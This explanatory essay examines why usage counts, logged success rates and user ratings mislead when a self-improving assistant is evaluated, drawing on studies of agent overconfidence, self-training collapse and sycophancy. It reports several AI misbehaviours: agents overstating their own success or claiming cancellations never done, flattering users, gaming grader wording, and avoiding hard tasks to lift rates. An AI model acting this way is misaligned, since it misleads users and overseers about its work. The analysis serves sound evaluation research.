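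After n picks, A is equally likely to have won any number of times from 0 to n, so each outcome has probability 1/(n + 1). This is because each order of picks in which A wins k times has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1).

In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 40% chance that one of the two equal skills ends up with more than 80% of the uses (20% for each skill). After a thousand uses, one more changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who sees skill A at a steady 85% could easily conclude that users prefer it.

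The 40% figure applies only to rules that pick at random in proportion to the counts, with both counts starting at one. Other rules behave differently:

- If the assistant always loads the skill with the higher count, whichever skill wins the first pick gets every later one.
- If it picks in proportion to the square of the counts, one skill eventually gets all further uses as well, though it may take longer.
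- If it ignores the counts in a fixed fraction of cases and picks evenly, the shares drift back towards one half.
- If it picks in proportion to the counts but starts both skills at ten, the chance that either takes more than 80% falls from 40% to about 0.3%.

EvoAgent's current matcher doesn't use the counter, so this can't happen there. It could happen in a marketplace that lists the most-installed skills first. If people trust the top of the list as the students in Joachims and colleagues' study did, early installations will lead to more installations, even if nobody has compared the skills.

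### Counts as targets for people

People can also raise a count deliberately. In 2026, employees of large technology companies competed to use the most *tokens*, the pieces of text, about four characters each, that a language model reads and writes. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing".

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that an employee built at Meta. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees kept AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

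Amazon employees built a similar leaderboard, KiroRank, named after the company's coding assistant. Some of them reportedly gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb it. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told employees their token use wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (Tech Newsday, 2026) describes one employee who began inflating their usage after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Employees could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and the same person called maximising the throughput "the most fun I've had at work".

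Both leaderboards soon closed. The notice on Meta's said it closed because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta told Munis that it hadn't asked the employee to take it down. Amazon said internally that its leaderboard had achieved its goal of making employees aware of AI. But heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, also told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon reportedly switched to a metric called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. In October, it published engineering guidelines that separate token use from value while keeping AI at the centre of software development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

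The evidence for gaming comes mostly from anonymous employees, so it can't show how much of the usage was waste. The leaderboards may also have done some good at first. Someone who has never tried a coding agent may need encouragement, and counting users is a reasonable way to check whether it worked. In LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), the founder Ankit Jain blames companies for judging performance by a metric meant for introducing the tools. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, and 57% considered this ineffective.

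Some companies have since started trying to reduce use instead. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months and then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). A cap controls costs, but low token use doesn't measure benefit any better than high use does, because an employee near the limit may skip either a pointless request or a very useful one.

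This matters for a self-improving assistant because its log doesn't record why people used it. If the exporter hired ten sales assistants and ranked them by how often they used AI skills, some would probably open conversations just to raise their counts. An assistant that kept the most-used skills would then be choosing them partly based on the employees' competition for rank.

### More code than releases

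Counts can rise much faster than useful output even when nobody is gaming them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of code changes, by up to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and software releases rose by only 30%.

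Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 summary for MIT Sloan, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because such agents can't release software directly. The 180% includes those agents. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

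Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for this work, so writing code faster mostly moves the delay to a later stage. The exporter could run into the same limit if the assistant drafts 28 letters in the time it once took to draft 10, but the exporter has time to check only 13. The count of drafts would then rise by 180% and the number of letters sent by 30%.

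The number of releases is only a proxy for useful software. The team also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had generally grown, though hardly at all in one marketplace, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and there isn't yet enough data to distinguish these explanations.

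## What does a success rate measure when nobody checks the result?

A logged success rate seems a better proxy than a usage count because it can fall when the assistant does bad work, but it depends on the rule that labels each attempt as a success or failure. EvoAgent never updates its success rates. Systems that do label attempts often rely on indirect evidence: a tool that returned no error, the agent's own verdict, a second model's assessment of the user's reply, the user's silence, or an edit that stayed in place.

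### Tool results and the agent's own verdict

The result of a tool call is the easiest evidence to log. If the assistant tells the mail program to send a quotation and gets no error, the quotation probably went out, but perhaps to the wrong buyer or with last year's prices. Checking for errors catches crashes and missing files, but misses any wrong instruction that the software can carry out. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe using tool error rates to find bugs when testing the coding assistant Cursor, but acknowledge that these rates don't directly measure whether the agent did a good job.

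The agent can instead judge whether the whole task succeeded, though it tends to greatly overestimate its success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three models from late 2025. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks actually solved |
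| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates mostly failed to rank working solutions above broken ones. Given one of each at random, the reviewer rated the working one higher 51% to 58% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore couldn't fix estimates that were too high simply by lowering them, because that wouldn't improve the ranking.

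Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped. The share of failed solutions that it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For a one-line fix that failed, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and estimated 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so the reviewer got no better at telling them apart.

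An agent's judgment of its own success is likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, even if newer models judge themselves better. Agents that operate websites often stop when they declare the task complete. *StressWeb* (2026) found that when the researchers disturbed the sites, these agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

### A second model reads the reply

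Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, describe a system that trains the model behind a personal assistant while people use it. After each turn, a judge model receives the assistant's output and whatever came next, which may be the user's reply or a tool's result. It gives one of three scores:

- +1 if the task seems to have moved forward, for example because the user says thanks or moves on, or a tool returns a result without an error
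- −1 if the user asks for another attempt, corrects the output or rephrases the request, or if the assistant's action causes an error
- 0 if the evidence is ambiguous

The system can ask the judge to score the same turn several times, and the majority decides the reward. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw-RL with three scores per turn and counted a tie as 0. The system drops a turn with a final score of 0 from training unless the reply contains a correction that the judge can turn into a hint.

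Voting removes some random errors. If the judge misreads a reply 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three readings will be wrong about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But if the exporter says thanks for a letter with a wrong delivery term, the judge can read the reply correctly all three times and still reward a bad letter.

The rule also counts some successes as failures. The judge is instructed to treat every request for a change as negative feedback, never as a new instruction. If the buyer in Hamburg raises an order from forty benches to sixty and the exporter asks for a new total, the assistant gets −1 for a quotation that was correct when written.

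OpenClaw-RL learned preferences quickly in its own tests, in which language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. It took about ten sessions on average before its opening replies met the simulated user's preferences three times in a row. The users could easily see when a reply didn't meet these preferences and complain about it, which makes this an easier case than a mistake the user overlooks. The teaching assistant, for instance, wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!".

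Cursor uses a similar signal to compare versions of its agent. According to Heule and Katz, a user who moves on to the next feature is a strong sign of success, and one who pastes an error message is a reliable sign of failure. That makes sense for programmers, who often run the code before moving on, but an exporter who sends a letter and turns to the next buyer hasn't tested the letter.

### Silence, and edits that stay

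Some customer support companies charge by the result, so they have to decide how to count customers who leave without saying whether they were helped. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, charges $0.99 for each "resolution". It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". It calls the second case an assumed resolution.

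Intercom says that a frustrated customer who leaves counts as resolved unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the resolution and the charge. But the resolution stands if the customer instead gives up, asks someone else or acts on a wrong answer. If the customer leaves after Fin guesses at an answer, that also counts as a resolution, but leaving after a clarifying question does not. Selecting agents for resolutions would therefore reward guessing over asking.

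Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how many failures pass without a complaint by having Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. Claude labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failures, the failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

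The exact figures call for some caution because Potts and Sudhof checked the labels mainly against those of another model, GPT-5.4, which could make the same mistakes. Most of the conversations also consist of a single request and answer, so the user sent no later message that could have contained a complaint. In longer conversations, the invisible share was still 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. There was an encouraging drop in the failure rate, from about 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which isn't surprising because no user saw the new answers.

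Waiting to see whether an edit survives avoids some of these problems. Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's project after fixed intervals. The rate falls when a user silently repairs the work by hand, which a log of the conversation wouldn't show, but it doesn't reflect errors that nobody has noticed. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written changes that entered established software projects in May and early June 2026, and found that 44% had no human reviewer on GitHub apart from the author. Some authors may have checked their own changes, but a change may also stay in a project without anyone having read it.

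The same label would work fairly well for the exporter's letters if the assistant compared each draft with the version sent. It would work worse for a customs code in a template, because a wrong code could stay there for months before an official rejects it. The label can also count good work as a failure, for instance if a programmer deletes sound code because the plan has changed.

### How 60 solved tasks become 89 logged successes

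Suppose the assistant solves 60 of 100 tasks. The labelling rule marks 95% of the solved tasks as successes, but also 50% of the unsolved ones, because many failures draw no complaint. The log then counts 0.95 × 60 = 57 real successes and 0.50 × 40 = 20 failures as successes, so it shows a success rate of 77%.

If p is the true success rate and q is the logged one, then

q = 0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + (0.95 − 0.50)p

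and solving for p gives

p = (q − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50)

With q = 0.77, p is 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.60, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

To use this correction, the maker needs someone to check samples of solved and unsolved tasks and find how often the rule passes each. The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 100 tasks, the logged rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.45 raises that error to about 9 points, even if the maker knows both pass rates exactly. If the rule passed solved and unsolved tasks equally often, the log would contain no information about p.

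Now suppose an update only makes failures more pleasant. The wrong letters are more fluent, the apologies are warmer, and 80% of unsolved tasks are logged as successes. The logged success rate rises to 89% (57 solved tasks and 32 unsolved ones out of 100), although the assistant still solves 60. Someone who still used the old correction would calculate (0.89 − 0.50) / 0.45 ≈ 0.87 and conclude that the assistant solves 87.

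At the old pass rates, the assistant would have to solve about 27 more tasks to raise the logged success rate by those 12 points. An update that solved ten more tasks would raise it by only 4.5 points, so a developer who chose between the two updates by logged success would release the one that solves no additional tasks. The share of logged successes that are actually failures also rises, from 26% to 36%, which matters if the assistant learns from logged successes.

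### Which attempts count?

A success rate can mislead even when every label is correct if the wrong attempts are in the denominator, for example because the system drops unclear cases. If 50 of 100 attempts look successful, 20 look like failures and 30 are unclear, the rate is 71% without the unclear cases. It would be 50% if they all counted as failures and 80% if they all counted as successes. Dropping them gives an accurate rate only if they succeed about as often as the rest. It can also let a model avoid bad scores, as Cursor found when it discarded broken tool calls from training.

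An assistant can also raise its success rate by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose it gets 80 routine letters and 20 customs problems a month, and succeeds at 90% of the letters and 30% of the customs problems. That is 72 + 6 = 78 of 100 tasks. If it starts declining customs problems, or the exporter stops asking about them, its success rate rises from 78% to 90%, although it succeeds at six fewer tasks a month.

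A change in the mix of tasks can even hide a decline on every type of task:

| | Routine letters solved | Customs problems solved | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 65% |
| June | 68 of 80 (85%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 75% |

The assistant got worse at both types of task, but the overall success rate rose by ten points because the exporter sent more routine letters. Separate rates for each type would show the decline.

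The mix of questions can lower a success rate as well as raise it. Intercom reports that Fin's average resolution rate has risen every month, to 67%, even as Fin handles more complex queries. If the queries did get harder, the average understates Fin's improvement. But the average covers a changing group of more than 7,000 teams, so the rise could come from better answers, a different mix of questions, or more people leaving without saying anything.

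### Real complaints as training data

Users stay silent more often than they complain, but complaints contain more information because they often describe what went wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from complaints. They used WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare models.

They first trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour answers that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Mistral's score barely changed with the LMSYS data but improved a lot with the WildChat data.

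Praise was a doubtful sign of a good answer. In both collections, requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed that people often praised a model for fulfilling a request it should have refused. The labels were also noisy because the classifier found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none.

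Liu and colleagues then tried to use the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rewrite the answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on the rewritten answers. The table gives the WildChat results on WildBench and MT-Bench, a set of 80 shorter questions. The two benchmarks use different scales.

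| Model and benchmark | Before training | Rewritten from scratch | Rewritten using the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the difficult ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

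In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) think the problem lies largely in the grading. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had a model insert four kinds of error, such as swapping cause and effect. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback about the error. For comparison, they also used 1,000 pieces of real feedback from conversations.

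| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The team then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better. On inserted errors, Gemini chose the fixed version in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. On real feedback, it chose the fixed version in only 34% and 54% of cases, respectively. In the remaining cases, it preferred the unfixed version or called a tie.

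The results with inserted errors are more convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. On the real data, a model decided whether an answer had dealt with the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for inserted errors (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and colleagues also used a model, GPT-4, to grade their trained models, so biased grading may explain part of their disappointing results. But better individual answers don't guarantee better training, and the explanation about detailed requests could also be right.

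More importantly for a success rate, a model seems to miss the same kinds of errors when it judges answers as when it writes them. When the larger model judged the smaller one's attempts, it picked the corrected answer 88% of the time on questions where it could repair the error unaided, and 72% of the time where it had needed feedback to do so. A second model that reviews the exporter's letters may therefore be least reliable on the errors that the assistant can't find either.

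Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded about half of the real feedback, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, because it wouldn't apply to other users. That makes sense for a model that serves everyone, but a personal assistant should keep such corrections, since they are the kind of thing it is supposed to learn.

### When can a user's verdict be trusted?

If failures labelled as successes enter training, the damage can build up with each round. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with small Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 trials, some for a year. In most, the model had to find and buy what a simulated user wanted in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and was scored from 0 to 100 on 50 separate tasks.

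When success was judged by the true outcome, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own success, its score averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In five year-long trials, the model also read the user's reaction before judging itself. Scores in those trials peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, below where they had started.

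Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge, which read only the request and the user's reaction and never changed during a trial. This worked fairly well while the simulated users reacted bluntly. When they became more polite, three of five trials collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one case the judge gave its top score to an exchange in which the model had bought nothing and the user left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!"

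An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised only 59% of real acceptances, down from 70%. Four of the five trials with this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached using the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up.

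The four good trials then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for trials that used the true outcome. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but trials with even fewer in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks, so the cause is still unclear.

Across 97 two-week trials, models with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 trials with a separate judge, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven models had final scores between 0 and 3.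 Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never learned anything.

These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shop they mostly learned just to complete a purchase. A larger model might recover from a few bad lessons, but it would still face a problem that appeared when Kongsilp moved to τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the simulated customer can't see the database the agent is supposed to change. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for cancelling bookings it had never cancelled. The judge correctly recognized that they were satisfied, so 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures.

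With the customers' reactions as judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% of tasks solved to 4% in 30 days. With the true outcome as judge, it fell to 13%, but the difference between the two results isn't statistically significant with three trials each. The decline with the true outcome may have come from an uneven mix of lessons. About three quarters came from airline tasks, which the model found easier, although there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise on. In that run, its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. With the customers' reactions as judge, even the airline score fell, from 25% to 2%.

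The exporter is sometimes in the same position as these customers. She can judge the tone of a letter when she reads it and compare its prices with her own list. But she may sincerely thank the assistant for a customs form with the wrong code, because the error won't come to light until the benches reach the border.

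## Can users tell whether the system helped them?

The exporter should find it easier to judge whether the assistant saves her time, which she experiences directly, than to spot a wrong customs code. But she writes each letter only once, so she can't observe how long it would have taken without the assistant. Perceived effectiveness can therefore be wrong even when the user is honest and attentive.

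### Faster or slower?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared such beliefs with measured times. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from these projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

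| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers would have believed that AI cut it to 80 minutes, while the trial suggests that AI lengthened it to 119. The estimated increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

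The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which none of them could observe because they did each task only once.

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort. A task that feels easier may also feel shorter, though Becker and colleagues didn't establish that this caused the error. Less effort is also a benefit in itself, which measuring time doesn't capture.

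### What METR revised

The slowdown finding is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, it shortened tasks by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

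METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because people who expected a lot from AI avoided the trial. Some refused to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20%, but if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the trial shows no effect. Lower pay probably added to the problem. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

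The developers may know roughly where AI helps without knowing by how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers could be right, because a researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time even if the project hardly needs one. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had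 overstated the gain.

Newer evidence strongly suggests that AI speeds up some technical work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

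METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of held-back tasks by asking everyone to speed up the same training script. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

Programmers today are therefore probably faster with AI, but it isn't clear how well they can judge the size of the gain. When METR reported on the survey in May 2026, it knew of only one study that had compared people's own estimates with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, its own 2025 trial. The 16 developers in that trial, who used early-2025 tools, were off by about 40 percentage points. This shows that large errors are possible, but today's could be smaller.

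A user may also correctly judge how much time the system saved them but overlook the work it created for others. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that with AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A programmer who saves an hour may not notice that a colleague spends part of that hour checking the code.

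### Advice that agrees with the user

When people ask for advice, they often want a particular answer. An AI model is *sycophantic* if it agrees with or flatters users excessively. In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether they were wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, said the user was not wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

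The example comes from a study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such answers affect readers.

In one experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it over eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Compared with people who had talked to the critical version, those who had talked to the agreeable one:

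- rated its answers 9% higher in quality
- were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions
- felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship

This experiment doesn't show that the agreeable version gave worse advice. Nobody had established who was right in these conflicts, and the critical version was instructed to disapprove even of people who had behaved well. Some participants may have been right to refuse an apology. The experiment also had no neutral version, because people often took neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of an unfair critic.

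The other two experiments are more convincing on this point. Participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a single answer. In the two experiments, an agreeable answer made them feel 62% and 43% more in the right than a critical one did, and 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

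Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. In a 2025 preprint of the study, the team reports that people described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. If the exporter is arguing with a buyer over a late container, she may honestly give her highest rating to a letter that puts all the blame on the buyer. An assistant that learned from her ratings would learn to take her side. Something similar happened in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

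### Approval and regret in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a broader problem, disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they had a Claude model rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

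Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

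To find out how users felt about such exchanges, the team examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This held for all three kinds and was consistent across subject areas.

The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was well below average where users had followed Claude's advice and acted against their own values, partly because the team identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent a message Claude drafted. But approval was above average where users had adopted a false belief. Most of these users still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. A thumbs down can therefore reveal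 a mistake the user has noticed, but users who still believe something false have no reason to give one.

Little is known about later regret. The team analysed each conversation separately, so it could find regret only if the user expressed it to Claude in the same conversation. If someone regretted a message a month later and told a friend, that regret wouldn't appear in the data. The users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question.

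High ratings for such conversations don't necessarily make a model worse. In another test, the team generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then selected the best using a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This changed the share of disempowering answers little. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it may have scored disempowering ones less favourably than the users did.

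### Are outside judges any better?

One could reply that users are the best judges of their own aims, and that researchers who overrule them are substituting their own preferences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that users' ratings may reflect people's lasting wish to defer to others. Someone who struggles to write to a former partner may really want a finished script, just as many people want a lawyer to write their letters.

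Outside judges also make mistakes. The experts in METR's first trial were further from the truth than the developers. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have given it too much weight. METR weakly favors the first explanation, but it is not a neutral judge of its own staff. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit users' verdicts as their standard, which they acknowledge reflect a particular community. They got similar results with other human judges, but their participants were all in the United States, where people may expect different things from an apology than people elsewhere do.

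Superficial wording can also sway AI judges. The grader in Anthropic's test sometimes classified two answers differently, even though they gave identical advice, because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A model trained to score well with that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

The reply is right about users' aims but not about the system's effects. If the exporter wants short, formal letters, nobody else can correct her. If she believes that the assistant saves her three hours a week, she is making a factual claim and can be wrong, as the developers were. Advice about a conflict involves both aims and effects. She decides how much the buyer's goodwill matters to her, but she can be wrong about whether the letter will lose her that goodwill.

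### Asking for one more version

A user may not have a single answer even about their own aims. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. In their model, even a platform that aims only to make its users better off can fail to do so if it can observe only how much they use it, because heavy use may come from impulse.

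A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the exporter asks the assistant to revise a letter, and each version takes her a minute to read. The first n versions each improve the letter by as much as three minutes of her own work would. After that, no version makes it any better, but each time there is a probability p that she impulsively asks for another. On average she then asks for p/(1 − p) useless versions, so her net benefit in minutes is

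2n − p/(1 − p)

| Useful versions (n) | Chance of another impulsive request (p) | Average number of versions | Net benefit in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 12 | −3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7 | 11 |

If a redesign makes it more tempting to ask again, use rises from 4 to 12 versions and the benefit turns negative. An exporter who knows her own habits would then be better off not opening the assistant. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, too, some users' activity rises steadily until they suddenly quit. But more use can also be a good sign. The exporter reads seven versions on average in both the second and the fourth row, yet gains 2 minutes in one case and 11 in the other. The benefit depends on whether the change made the assistant more useful or only more tempting.

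Behaviour therefore reveals what people want when impulse has little influence on it. A choice made in advance, such as which tasks to hand to the assistant next month, is usually better evidence than another click late in the evening. The model rests on the debatable assumption that considered preferences are the ones that count. For example, the exporter may resolve every January to write her own letters but be happier each time she gives up.

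### When is a verdict informative?

A user's verdict is most informative when the user can check the result, finds out soon, and has no stake in being agreed with. The exporter's opinions on four matters meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Her verdict | Can she check it? | How soon? | Stake in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prices in the quotation are right. | Yes, against her price list | In minutes | None |
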